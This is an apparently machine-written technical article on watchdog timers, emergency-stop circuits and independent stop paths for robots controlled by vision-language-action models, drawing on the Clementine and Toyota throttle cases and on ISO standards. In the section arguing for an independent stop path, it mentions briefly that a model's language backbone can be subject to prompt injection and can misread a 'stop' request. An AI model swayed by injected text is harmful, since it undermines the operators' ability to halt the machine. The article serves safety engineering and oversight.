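# Watchdog timers and independent emergency stops for robots and agents run by learned models

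## Watchdogs, emergency stops and learned controllers

A watchdog timer triggers a corrective action unless the component it supervises resets it in time. An emergency stop lets a person halt a machine with a single action, overriding the machine's other functions. Both are much older than robots that run on neural networks, and both exist for cases in which the software controlling a machine freezes or does the wrong thing, so something else has to stop the machine.

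A robot arm is packing boxes under the control of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. A carton tips over, and just as a worker reaches in to set it upright, the process that runs the model hangs. The model can no longer respond to the worker's hand or a shouted "stop", but the motors still have power and their electronics still hold the last movements the model sent. A timer that runs out when new commands fail to arrive, a sensor that detects the hand at the edge of the packing station, or a red button that the worker presses could still stop the arm, but only if the signal reaches the motors without passing through the hung process.

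### How a watchdog timer works

CentOS's *Watchdogs*, a guide to running Linux in vehicles, gives the example of a hardware timer outside the program it supervises. The program sets the timeout and starts the timer, then writes to it after each round of regular work to restart the countdown. (Engineers call this petting or kicking the watchdog.) If the program or the operating system crashes, or the program becomes too slow, the write does not arrive in time and the timer expires. This triggers a corrective action, typically an interrupt that starts a recovery routine or a reset of the whole computer. Some watchdogs trigger the interrupt first and then the reset; others accept a write only within a set time window, or only with the right answer to a small calculation.

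Rebooting fixes many frozen computers, but a robot's watchdog has to bring the machine to a safe state first, meaning one in which it causes no unacceptable risk. A computer can take many seconds to boot, and in the meantime the arm may keep moving or drop what it holds. For the packing arm, the safe state is probably standstill with the brakes on. Some other machines are dangerous without power, so their watchdogs have to hand over to a fallback controller, a simple controller that brings the machine to a safe state when the main controller is late or wrong.

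A heartbeat is a periodic signal by which a component shows that it is still running. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a similar signal for remote-controlled mobile machinery. Makers must ensure that the machinery stops by itself when it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

A heartbeat shows little more than that the code sending it is running. In the packing arm, one part of the program might send heartbeats every 10 milliseconds while another part waits forever for the graphics processor to return a result, and the watchdog would never expire. A deadline watchdog catches this failure because it checks whether a particular result, here the next set of movements, arrived on time. A result that arrives on time can still be out of date if the model computed it from an old image, so the designer also has to limit the observation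 age, which is the time between capturing the sensor data and executing the command based on it.

### Emergency stops, protective stops and stop categories

*Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard on emergency stops, requires that a single human action activate the stop and that it be available at all times, in every operating mode. Once activated, the stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The standard also forbids designers to use the emergency stop, which works only when someone activates it, as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

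The European Commission describes an emergency stop device as both the control that a person operates and the components that stop the machine's hazardous functions. So if a red button only sends a message to a robot's planning software, that software is part of the device and has to be as dependable as the button.

A safety function triggers a protective stop automatically, for example when a light curtain or a pressure-sensitive mat detects someone. The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, uses the definition from ISO's robot standard, under which a protective stop ends motion for safeguarding and retains the program logic so that work can resume. Microsoft's *5.1 Robot Safety Basics*, a company safety rule, requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop.

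Either kind of stop can bring a machine to rest in more than one way. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three stop categories, which the robot-arm maker Universal Robots explains in its documentation, *Stop Categories*. The everyday machines in the table are illustrative examples.

| Stop category | What happens | Everyday machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | A paper shredder when someone pulls the plug |
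| 1 | Controlled braking, then power goes off | A treadmill that slows its belt smoothly before it cuts the motor's supply |
| 2 | Controlled braking, and power stays on | A self-balancing scooter that halts and keeps its motors working to stay upright |

The stop category affects a robot arm's path as well as its power. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop in which each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm can leave its programmed path. In category 1, the arm follows its path to a standstill and then loses power. ISO permits only these two categories for an emergency stop, so an emergency stop always ends with the power off. A protective stop may also use category 2. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-Rated Stop Function* describes the same division for Doosan's arms.

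### Where the learned model sits

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), divides a vision-language-action model (VLA) into three parts. A visual encoder converts camera images into numerical representations. A language backbone, which is a large language model, combines these with the verbal instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into movement commands. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. OpenVLA, a freely available example, has 7 billion parameters. Running a network that large takes time, so many VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements from one inference. The robot carries out the chunk without looking again, and Li and colleagues call this period a visual "blind spot".

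The camera feeds the computer that runs the model, the computer sends the chunk to a motor controller, and the motor controller sets the current in the motors. The motor controller is a conventional device that compares each joint's actual position or speed with the commanded one, many times a second, and corrects the difference. It does this without the model, so when the model hangs, the arm still carries out the rest of the last chunk. At 20 movements per second, a chunk of 20 would keep it going for up to a second. If the chunk consisted of positions, the arm then comes to rest at the last one, but if it consisted of speeds and the motor controller has no timeout of its own, the arm keeps moving at the last speed. A stop that works when the model hangs therefore has to act on the motor controller or its power supply.

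### The timing condition

A stop can work as designed and still come too late. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls the time available the "fault-tolerant time interval", which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) defines as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The chip maker Texas Instruments likens it to the "process safety time" in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

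CentOS divides the time that a system needs into detection and reaction, and requires the sum to stay below the interval. On a machine with moving parts it helps to count the stopping time separately, because an arm or a spindle keeps moving after its controller has reacted. Schneider Electric, in a manual for its motor drives, warns people to stay out of the zone of operation while an axis coasts down. Every design then has to meet this condition:

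detection time + reaction time + stopping time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model hangs while the packing arm's gripper is moving at 0.5 metres per second toward a hand 250 millimetres away. At that speed, the gripper would reach the hand in 500 milliseconds. The watchdog has a timeout of 200 milliseconds, and detection takes that long in the worst case, when the model hangs immediately after a reset. The motor controller then needs 50 milliseconds to react and the arm needs 150 to brake, so the arm stops within 400 milliseconds and the design passes. Now suppose that a healthy inference sometimes takes 350 milliseconds, and an engineer raises the timeout to 400 to avoid false alarms. In the worst case, stopping now takes 600 milliseconds. If the arm brakes evenly, the gripper hits the hand at almost 0.3 metres per second.

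The right-hand side of the condition is harder to determine than the left. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, engineers in the car industry can record definitively when a fault occurs, but they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. In the packing station, the hand was still. If it also moves toward the gripper at 0.5 metres per second, the gap closes in 250 milliseconds, and the design that passed now fails because contact comes just as the arm begins to brake. Designers can slow the arm down, keep people farther away or shorten the stop. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 edition of the safety standard for industrial robots, includes functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, and an annex on how to measure both. The same calculation applies to the emergency stop button, except that detection then includes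 the time a person takes to see the danger and reach the button, which alone can take 500 milliseconds.

### The argument for an independent stop path

An independent stop path carries a stop request to the actuator without using any component of the controller it must be able to stop. The argument for building one has four premises.

First, a learned model may respond too late. In the extreme case it hangs, but some slowness is built in. Li and colleagues explain that decoders that produce a movement piece by piece take longer as the movement gains dimensions, and that decoders that refine a movement in several passes have to run a network several times for each output. They also warn that where milliseconds matter, the delay added by a safety check can make a correct decision useless.

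Second, the model may misinterpret the request. When a person says or types "stop" to a VLA, the language backbone processes the word as another input, alongside the images and the original instruction, and the model outputs whatever movement training has made likely for that combination. That may well usually be a halt. But the backbone also has the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. A button that opens an electrical contact avoids these problems because it requires no interpretation.

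Third, the model may fail from the same cause that made the stop necessary. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables two channels that were meant to back each other up. In an example from CentOS, systemd, which starts and manages the services on a Linux computer, can restart a service that no longer responds, but if the kernel crashes, systemd stops too and the monitoring ends. A VLA that supervises its own movements has more in common with what it supervises, because both use the same processor, camera, power supply and training data. If the model fails to recognise a hand, it won't steer around the hand or stop for it.

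Fourth, nobody can verify a network with billions of parameters the way an engineer verifies a small circuit. An engineer can list how each part of a stop circuit might fail and check that the motors still lose power in each case, using duplicate parts to cover the faults that would otherwise defeat the stop. No comparable list exists for a large network, and Li and colleagues count certified robustness among the field's open problems. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning separately from ordinary safety logic units, with separate rules for assessing conformity.

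These premises call for more than one device. A watchdog deals with much of the lateness, but it can't stop a model that misinterprets "stop" and keeps sending commands on time, so a machine also needs an emergency stop button. Better verification methods may one day narrow the gap between network and circuit, but even a model with a full proof of correctness stops working when its processor loses power. A learned model may still request a stop. If it detects trouble early, it is a useful extra trigger, provided that the other ways of stopping the motors work without it.

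The main objection is that a stop path which shares nothing with the model also lacks the model's information about the scene, so it may stop the machine at the wrong moment or in the wrong way. If the arm is swinging a pan of hot oil past someone, an abrupt halt may spill it. If the gripper has closed on a finger, stopping keeps the finger trapped. A category 0 stop can make the arm leave its path and hit something beside it, and it makes a self-balancing scooter fall over.

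Under ISO's standard, the designer settles these questions in advance. The emergency stop has to halt hazardous movement without creating additional hazards, which can mean braking at a particular rate or shutting down in a fixed sequence, and it must not interfere with releasing trapped people. Some equipment may have to stay on. For instance, cutting the current to an electromagnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece by magnetic force, could let the workpiece fly off. After this design work, the person at the button should be able to press it without weighing the consequences. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and the European Union's Machinery Regulation makes the same exception.

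That answer is convincing for a fixed arm with a known task, but weaker for a general-purpose robot, whose designer cannot list in advance everything it might hold or everyone who might stand near it. ISO's *Robotics* covers industrial workplaces but not consumer robots or service robots among the public, where the difficulty is greatest. One response is runtime assurance, in which a system checks a controller's behaviour during operation and replaces commands that would break a safety condition. A fallback controller could then set the pan down instead of freezing in mid-swing, but it would need its own sensors and software, and each addition makes it harder to verify.

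## Watchdog design faults in the Clementine spacecraft and Toyota's throttle control

A watchdog timer needs no sensors and hardly any software, so engineers can verify it far more easily than a fallback controller. But they can also leave it switched off or connect it so that it never expires. The Clementine spacecraft's builders left a watchdog unused, and it lost its fuel when its computer hung. Toyota's electronic throttle control had a working watchdog, but according to expert witnesses in an American lawsuit, most of the software could fail without setting it off. Both machines ran conventional programs rather than learned models.

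### Clementine, 7 May 1994

The US Department of Defense and NASA launched Clementine in January 1994 to test lightweight sensors. It mapped the Moon for about two months, left lunar orbit on 3 May and was due to fly past the asteroid Geographos in August. Sorensen and Spudis's *The Clementine mission* lists a radiation-hardened 1750A processor as the spacecraft's main computer and 12 thrusters for attitude control.

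*Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) describes the failure in detail. The 1750 handled telemetry and could also fire the thrusters, but only in emergencies, because ground controllers commanded all routine firings. On 7 May it raised a floating-point exception, which signals an arithmetic error such as division by zero. The software had handled about 3,000 of these before, but this time the data arriving on Earth varied wildly and then froze. Controllers sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset revived the computer, but by then one or more thrusters had nearly emptied the tanks and set the spacecraft spinning at 80 revolutions per minute, which ended the flight to Geographos.

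NASA confirms that a computer problem at 14:39 Universal Time on 7 May made a thruster fire until the propellant was gone. The Naval Research Laboratory, which built the spacecraft, also blames an onboard computer glitch. Accounts of the fault differ. *Crash and Burn*, another article on Ganssle's website, describes a sequencing error that opened the valves of four thrusters and used up the hydrazine. *lessons from mistakes*, by the Aerospace Corporation, which investigates failures on American military space missions, reports that the computer froze immediately after a command to fire a thruster. Ganssle thinks that the code ran wild and fired thrusters it should never have enabled. A simple timer on the valve would have been enough if the computer froze after a valid command, but code that has run wild can open the valve again.

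Clementine's designers had foreseen a stuck thruster and written a software timeout to close a valve that had been open too long. But the timeout ran on the 1750, so when the 1750 hung, the timeout stopped too, and the valve stayed as the last command had left it. The software resets sent from the ground failed for much the same reason, since a processor has to be running properly to receive and execute them. A hardware reset acts on the processor's circuitry and doesn't depend on the program.

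The 1750 also had a watchdog timer built into its hardware. According to Ganssle, the project left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer. People on Earth therefore had to notice hangs and send resets, which they had already done about 16 times before 7 May. Ganssle concludes that the mission was lost for lack of a few lines of watchdog code, but he adds that the software team doubted whether a simple watchdog would have caught this failure. A crashed program that still executes instructions can reset the timer by accident. If the watchdog had expired, though, it would probably have saved the fuel, since the hardware reset from the ground did close the valves.

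The project had other weaknesses besides the unused watchdog. *Mission Implementation*, a chapter of the National Research Council's review, describes a 22-month development schedule that even the project's managers considered far too ambitious. The team launched the spacecraft before finishing and testing all the software, and the computers crashed many times in flight. The council thinks the resulting strain on an exhausted operations team may have contributed to the loss. The Aerospace Corporation adds that engineers had prepared software patches but not uploaded them.

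Engineers on a later mission, the Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR), concluded from Clementine that this function belongs in hardware, so they hard-wired a timer to cut off the thrusters even if the computer shut down. During an emergency in flight, the thrusters fired thousands of times, and the timer ended each firing immediately. The Aerospace Corporation attributes the emergency to a computer crash similar to Clementine's, but *The NEAR Rendezvous* gives another cause. The main engine's normal start-up jolt exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low, and the script for aborting a burn was missing a command. If that is right, the timer protected the fuel from a working computer that was following a faulty script. NEAR reached its asteroid 13 months late.

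### Rules for the hardware

Clementine's unused watchdog was part of the processor it would have supervised. Ganssle advises against such internal watchdogs except in cheap or harmless products, mainly because most of them share the processor's clock. If a bad solder joint stops the clock, the program and the watchdog's countdown both stop. An external watchdog with its own clock and circuit keeps counting. It can be a small second processor that costs about fifty cents, with an output wired to the interlocks that make the machine safe.

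The supervised program also must not be able to switch the watchdog off or change its settings. Ganssle tells designers to assume that crashed code will do the worst thing it can, and he finds gaps in the protection on several chips. Some of Texas Instruments' Stellaris processors lock the watchdog's settings behind a code, but the program can use the same code to unlock them. Motorola's MCF5204 lets a program write the settings only once, but the program can still change the processor's restart address, so a reset may lead back into bad code.

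If a program gets stuck in a short loop that contains the reset instruction, an ordinary watchdog never expires. A windowed watchdog catches this because it also treats a reset that is too early as a failure. One of Freescale's processors has a mode that accepts the reset only in the last quarter of the timeout period. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, a reset after 80 milliseconds is accepted, but a program stuck in a 2-millisecond loop would cause the watchdog to restart the processor on the loop's first pass.

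Ganssle wants a watchdog to reset the processor and everything attached to it when the timer expires. Many designers prefer to trigger an interrupt so that a routine can record what went wrong, but that routine has to run on a processor that has just crashed. On some Motorola processors, a crash can corrupt the stack pointer, which holds the address where an interrupt saves the program's state. The interrupt then causes a second fault, and the processor halts until it is reset. An interrupt is acceptable if the hardware forces a reset shortly afterwards, whatever the routine does.

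The hardware also has to force every dangerous output into its safe state when the watchdog expires, and hold it there during the reset. Ganssle once saw this fail in a gauge that measured the thickness of hot steel with gamma rays. The software crashed, and the watchdog closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source. The vice president of engineering then put his head in the path of the beam. The crashed code was still executing, and it caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter. A latch that only a person could release, like the one on an emergency stop, would have kept the shutter closed.

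Even a perfect reset can't repair every fault. Ganssle mentions a digital camera that never started again after its software wrote faulty data to permanent memory. Switching to a backup computer may not help either if both computers run the same program. According to the Aerospace Corporation, a calculation that the Ariane 501 rocket no longer needed in flight raised an exception. The system treated this as a hardware fault, stopped the active computer and switched to the backup, which hit the same error and also stopped, and the rocket destroyed itself. After a few resets in quick succession, a machine should usually stay in its safe state and wait for a person.

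For the same reason, a watchdog should leave a record each time it expires. One manufacturer had several thousand devices in use when customers complained that the buttons had become slow. Ganssle and his colleagues traced the problem to an unconnected input that crashed the software up to several thousand times a second. The watchdog had restarted the software after each crash, and nobody had noticed.

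### Toyota's throttle control

A car's throttle valve limits the air entering the engine and so controls its power. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the valve with an electronic one. Sensors measure the pedal's position, software calculates how far to open the throttle, and an electric motor moves the valve.

In 2007 a 2005 Camry crashed in Oklahoma, killing one of the two women in it. The resulting lawsuit, *Bookout v. Toyota*, went to trial in October 2013, and the plaintiffs called software engineer Michael Barr as an expert witness. He and his team had examined Toyota's source code in a secure room over about 18 months. *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial, describes 24 tasks, separate programs that take turns on the main processor and should all keep running.

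One task, which Barr calls Task X, calculates the throttle angle and writes it to memory. A separate motor control task reads the angle and moves the valve. If Task X dies, meaning the operating system stops running it, the motor control task keeps using the last angle. (The packing arm's motor controller does the same with the last speed it received from a hung model.) The operating system keeps a record of which tasks to run, and according to Barr, one flipped bit in the wrong place in that record is enough to kill a task. A hardware disturbance or a software bug that overwrites memory can flip a bit.

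The watchdog should have caught the death of Task X, but Toyota's software reset it from inside a timer interrupt routine. A hardware timer interrupts the processor at fixed intervals. Each time, the processor suspends the current task, runs this short routine and then returns to the task. The timer doesn't depend on Task X or on most of the other tasks, so the interrupts continued after Task X had died, and each one restarted the watchdog's countdown.

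Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who testified for the plaintiffs, says in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014) that the watchdog detected the death of only one task, which ran every millisecond. The software also checked for processor overload, but a dead task reduces the load. The overload protection was slow. Barr found that an overload could disturb the vehicle for up to 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 68 miles per hour travels about 45 metres.

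In one vehicle test that Barr presented, the driver had set a speed of 68 miles per hour when Task X died. The throttle stuck, and the car accelerated to more than 90. No fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Toyota had built five fail-safe modes, ranging from limited pedal control to shutting off the engine. But Barr says all five ran inside Task X, as did most of the code that records faults, so the failure that stuck the throttle disabled them too.

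Barr also lists what happened when each of the 24 tasks died. The watchdog caught one death, and fifteen went undetected in at least one vehicle test. In the other eight cases, something other than the watchdog stalled the engine or cut its fuel, four times only after the driver moved the accelerator or brake pedal. Eight of the fifteen undetected deaths are less dangerous than the rest, because those tasks each control the spark in a single cylinder and losing one is more likely to make the engine run roughly than to make the car speed up, but the watchdog should still have caught all fifteen.

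### The monitor processor's brake check

Toyota's design included a second processor, the monitor chip, which ran its own software and whose functions included a "brake echo check". The main processor sent its reading of the brake pedal back to the monitor chip, which cut the fuel if the reading was wrong. After Task X died, this check could detect a fault only when the brake pedal changed state, presumably because the main processor's reading no longer changed with the pedal.

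A driver who wasn't braking when the task died could trigger the check by pressing the brake pedal, but one who was already braking, even lightly, had to release the pedal completely first. In another test, at about 45 miles per hour with the brake on, no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds, until the driver released the pedal. Few people in a runaway car would think to release the brake. Pumping the brakes doesn't help if the foot never leaves the pedal, and with an open throttle it also uses up the vacuum that assists the brakes. According to government measurements Koopman cites, holding a car against a fully open throttle takes 15 to 44 pounds of pedal force with the vacuum and an average of 175 pounds without it.

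Barr argues that a better rule, at no extra cost per car, would have been for the monitor chip to reset the engine computer if the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. At speed, he says, the driver would barely notice the reset. The rule would also work regardless of why the throttle was open.

A second processor helps only if it has independent information. Toyota fitted two accelerator sensors, but Koopman points out that both signals passed through the same input block on the same chip. A fault there could corrupt both readings, leaving neither processor with a correct one. He recommends that each processor read one sensor directly and that the two compare results.

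### Did the software cause the crash?

Before the trial, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, had asked NASA to investigate Toyota's throttle control. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) describes two hypothetical ways in which the electronics could open the throttle without recording a fault. One requires two specific electrical faults in the pedal sensors. The other is a malfunction in the main processor that the monitor misses, the kind of failure Barr later described. NASA's engineers examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no path that would start such a malfunction.

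NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported, but said that the lack of proof did not rule out an electronic cause. Complaints had not risen across all Toyota models when the electronic throttle was introduced, but they had risen with publicity. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced the result in much stronger terms, saying there was no electronic cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas.

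The plaintiffs' experts replied that NASA had worked from incomplete and partly wrong information. Toyota had told NASA that the main processor's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but according to Barr the 2005 Camry's could not. NASA also believed that the software stored several copies of the throttle variables so that it could detect a corrupted one, but Barr found no second copy of the commanded throttle angle or of the operating system's critical data. NASA had not reviewed the monitor chip's software either. These gaps are serious, particularly because they concern the protections that would have to fail for a fault to cause unintended acceleration.

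Toyota's lawyer argued that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake and braked too late. Toyota's software expert, from the engineering firm Exponent, testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic fault. Exponent had made largely the same argument in a public report for Toyota. According to Koopman's summary, its engineers could not find a realistic fault that escaped the fail-safes or a vehicle-level test that produced unchecked acceleration.

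The objection about realism has some force, because the plaintiffs' tests show what happens once Task X is dead, but not how often it dies or that it died in the Oklahoma car. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and said that restarting the car removes the evidence. He judged an undetected death of Task X more likely than not, based on skid marks, testimony that the driver was braking, and the absence of a mechanical fault.

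Koopman answers that rare faults become common in a large fleet. He assumes that 430,000 Camrys from one model year are each driven for an hour a day, and that each chip has 0.2 dangerous hardware faults per million hours, which gives about 31 such faults a year. NASA put complaints of unintended acceleration from all causes at about one per 100,000 vehicles a year, or about four for the same 430,000 cars. Most of the faults therefore can't be producing runaway cars that drivers report. Even allowing for unreported incidents, a fault that counts as "dangerous" in this calculation is far from certain to open the throttle.

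The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages and continued to deny that its throttle control was defective. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and Koopman notes that this one had no technical training. The cause of the Oklahoma crash remains disputed. The evidence that the watchdog was faulty is much stronger, because it comes from the code and the vehicle tests and doesn't depend on what caused the crash.

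### Making every task check in

Koopman's rule is that the death of any single task must stop the software from resetting the watchdog. The standard way to achieve this is to give each task a flag of its own, which it sets only after completing its work. A supervisor task collects the flags and is the only part of the software that may reset the watchdog:

```
each task, after completing a cycle of work:
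    flag[task] = true

supervisor, every 10 ms:
    for each task:
        if flag[task]:
            flag[task] = false
            time_left[task] = limit[task]
        else:
            time_left[task] = time_left[task] - 10 ms
            if time_left[task] <= 0:
                halt              # no more watchdog resets
    reset_watchdog()
```

A hypothetical throttle controller has three tasks, each with a time limit slightly longer than its period to allow for normal delays. The controller's hardware watchdog has a timeout of 30 milliseconds.

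| Task | Period | Limit | Longest time from death to watchdog expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | 10 ms | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| Throttle calculation | 50 ms | 60 ms | 90 ms |
| Temperature check | 200 ms | 220 ms | 250 ms |

Now the throttle calculation dies while the other two tasks keep running. In the worst case, the supervisor runs at time 0, and the throttle calculation sets its flag just afterwards and then dies. At 10 milliseconds the supervisor finds the flag, clears it and starts the 60-millisecond limit. No further flag arrives, so the limit runs out at 70 milliseconds and the supervisor halts. It last reset the watchdog at 60 milliseconds, so the watchdog expires at 90. A car at 68 miles per hour travels less than 3 metres in that time. If a timer interrupt reset the watchdog directly, as in the Camry, the watchdog would never expire.

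The longest detection time for each task is its limit plus the watchdog's timeout. A designer can therefore choose the limit by working backwards from the fault-tolerant time interval, after subtracting the time needed to react and stop. If 250 milliseconds is too long for the temperature check, that task has to run more often or have a shorter limit. If the supervisor stops running, it no longer resets the watchdog, which expires within 30 milliseconds.

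Ganssle proposes a variant in which each task increments a counter, and the supervisor checks that every count lies between a minimum and a maximum. This also catches a task that runs too often. If the supervisor checks once a second, a task with a period of 50 milliseconds should reach a count of about 20. However, this variant detects failures more slowly. If the designer accepts counts from 18 to 22, a task that dies just after its eighteenth run passes the next check, and the supervisor doesn't detect the failure until the check after that, 1.1 seconds after the task died. For tasks with irregular timing, Ganssle suggests measuring the counts while running the full test suite, perhaps for days, and setting the limits from the results. He would leave out tasks that run only once an hour, or give them a separate limit of several hours.

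### Checking the order of the steps

A task can check in on time and still skip part of its work. If Task X skipped its fail-safe checks and went straight to writing the throttle angle, it would still set its flag. Logical supervision addresses this by checking whether the steps ran in the right order.

Ganssle does this with one variable and two checkpoints. In simplified numbers, the program sets the variable to 5 at the start of each cycle. The first checkpoint adds 1 and checks that the result is 6. The last checkpoint adds 2, checks that the result is 8, resets the watchdog and sets the variable to zero. If the program skips the first checkpoint, the result at the last one is 7, so the program halts and the watchdog expires. If crashed code calls the last checkpoint repeatedly, the variable goes from zero to 2, which also fails the check.

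Crashed code could also jump into the middle of the last checkpoint, past the test and just before the instruction that resets the watchdog. Ganssle therefore has the program test the variable a second time to catch such a jump. Designers can add a checkpoint for each important step, such as reading the pedal or running a fail-safe check.

### Results that are on time and wrong

None of these methods tests whether a result is correct. Ganssle writes that even a windowed watchdog reveals corrupt data only if the corruption disturbs the program's execution. He suggests separate checks for corrupt data, such as testing whether the values passed between parts of a program are reasonable.

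The Camry's software stored the commanded throttle angle as a number in memory. Barr points out that if something corrupted that number, the rest of the software could not distinguish the result from a driver pressing the pedal. While Task X was running, it recalculated the number every 8 milliseconds, so a corrupted value would not last long. But if Task X itself miscalculated, it would keep writing wrong numbers, and even a watchdog that checked every task and every step would never expire. Detecting this error requires a monitor that compares the command with other evidence, as Barr's proposed rule does with the brake pedal.

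## The emergency-stop circuit of an industrial robot

A person beside a robot can notice a wrong command even if it arrives on time, but that helps only if the person can stop the machine. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant. In 1981 he climbed over a safety fence and accidentally activated the robot he was repairing, and its arm crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues didn't know that.

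An emergency stop button requires no such knowledge. The circuit behind it should also keep working when a wire breaks or a part fails, and most of its design serves that purpose.

### From the button to the motor

The red button at the packing station contains two normally closed contacts, which are switches that conduct electricity until someone presses the button. Each contact has its own loop of wire, and a small current flows through both loops while the robot is working. When the worker presses the button, it mechanically forces both contacts open and then latches, so they stay open after the worker lets go.

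Both loops end at a safety relay. If the current in either loop stops, the relay switches off the signals that allow the motors to produce torque. Larger installations use a safety controller to do the same job. This is a small computer whose processors check each other, and it can handle many buttons, gates and light curtains.

Those signals go to safe torque off (STO) in the motor drives, the electronics that feed the motors. To turn a motor, a drive has to keep switching current from one winding to the next. STO blocks the switching, so the motor produces no torque, even if the drive still has power and its software is still commanding a movement. Clementine's thruster valve stayed open because nothing cancelled the last command, whereas a motor with STO runs only while its drive keeps receiving a signal that permits it.

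A motor without torque can't hold up a raised arm, so the joints also have brakes. Springs press these brakes closed, and electromagnets hold them open while the robot is running. When the stop circuit cuts the current to the magnets, the springs close the brakes. The same thing happens in a power failure.

That is a category 0 stop. In category 1, the safety relay signals the robot's controller to brake the arm along its path, and a timer in the relay activates STO after a fixed delay. If the controller has hung, the arm may keep moving until the delay ends. With a delay of 500 milliseconds and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, it would travel 250 millimetres, the whole distance to the hand in the earlier example. Designers therefore have to include the full delay in the timing condition.

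To restart the arm, the worker first twists the button to release it, which closes the contacts but doesn't move the arm. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, sets rules for the next step, which Wen and Tan (2026) summarise in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. If the risk assessment calls for a manual reset, the reset must be a separate action that creates no hazard and only lets the control system accept a start command. The position of the reset button should help prevent a restart while someone is in the danger zone. Wen and Tan's circuit reacts only when the reset signal changes from off to on, so a reset button jammed in the pressed position can't clear the next stop.

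### Broken wires, welded contacts and short circuits

The circuit uses normally closed contacts so that a broken wire interrupts the current and stops the arm immediately. If the contacts instead closed when someone pressed the button, a broken wire would go unnoticed until an emergency, when pressing the button would do nothing.

Other faults keep current flowing when it should stop. Too much current can weld a contact shut, and damaged insulation can let current bypass a contact. The second loop can still stop the robot if the first has one of these faults, and comparing the loops reveals many of them.

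| Fault | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire in one loop | The arm stops as if someone had pressed the button | One loop is dead while the other is live |
| Welded contact in the button, or a short circuit across it | The next press interrupts only the other loop, which still stops the arm | One loop stays live after the press, and the relay refuses to reset |
| Short circuit from the power supply to one loop | The same as a welded contact | Test pulses find it without a press |
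| Short circuit between the two loops | None at first, but with a welded contact it can keep both loops live | A test pulse from one loop appears in the other |
| Welded contact in the safety relay's output | A second output contact in series still cuts the signal | A monitoring contact can't close, and the relay refuses to reset |

Test pulses are interruptions in a loop's supply that are too brief to trigger a stop. The safety controller interrupts the two loops at different times and checks that each gap arrives at the right input. If a gap is missing, current is reaching the loop from somewhere else. The relay's monitoring contact is rigidly linked to the output contacts and can close only when they are open. If an output contact welds shut, the monitoring contact stays open, which reveals a fault that the relay's coil current would not.

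Test pulses can't detect a welded contact in the button, because it conducts them just as a healthy closed contact does. The fault shows up only when someone presses the button, which may not happen for years on a well-run line. If the other loop also develops a fault before then, the button no longer works. People therefore have to test emergency stop buttons regularly by pressing them.

### Performance levels

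ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning in a way that would prevent the stop. It has five performance levels, from PL a to PL e. PL c requires fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, PL d fewer than 10⁻⁶ and PL e fewer than 10⁻⁷. The designer chooses the required level based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it.

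The level also depends on the circuit's structure, which the standard divides into five categories. In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the stop. Category 2 adds periodic tests, but a fault between tests can still disable the stop. Category 3 requires that no single fault disables the stop, although undetected faults may accumulate until it fails. Category 4 also requires enough fault detection to prevent accumulated faults from disabling the stop.

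According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO's 2011 robot standards required PL d and category 3 for safety functions in general, while the 2025 edition gives each function its own default. The default is PL d for a protective stop but only PL c for an emergency stop, and a designer may deviate from it after a more thorough risk assessment. The emergency stop probably has a lower default because it is a backup for when other safeguards have failed, whereas a light curtain has to work every time someone walks through it.

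### Two processors on one chip

Manufacturers increasingly want to run safety functions on the same powerful chips that do the rest of a machine's computing. Wen and Tan tested this idea with support from Volvo Group. Their goal was a single-chip emergency stop that meets category 3 and PL d, for use in autonomous vehicles in ports, mines and logistics hubs.

Channel A of the prototype runs on a Cortex-R5 processor built into the chip. Channel B runs on a MicroBlaze, a processor formed from the chip's programmable logic. The two differ in architecture, memory and program code, so the same design error is less likely to disable both. Each channel reads the button's contacts itself and is in one of four states: starting up, running, stopped by the button, or stopped by an internal fault. After either kind of stop, someone has to press reset, and the channel then repeats its start-up checks.

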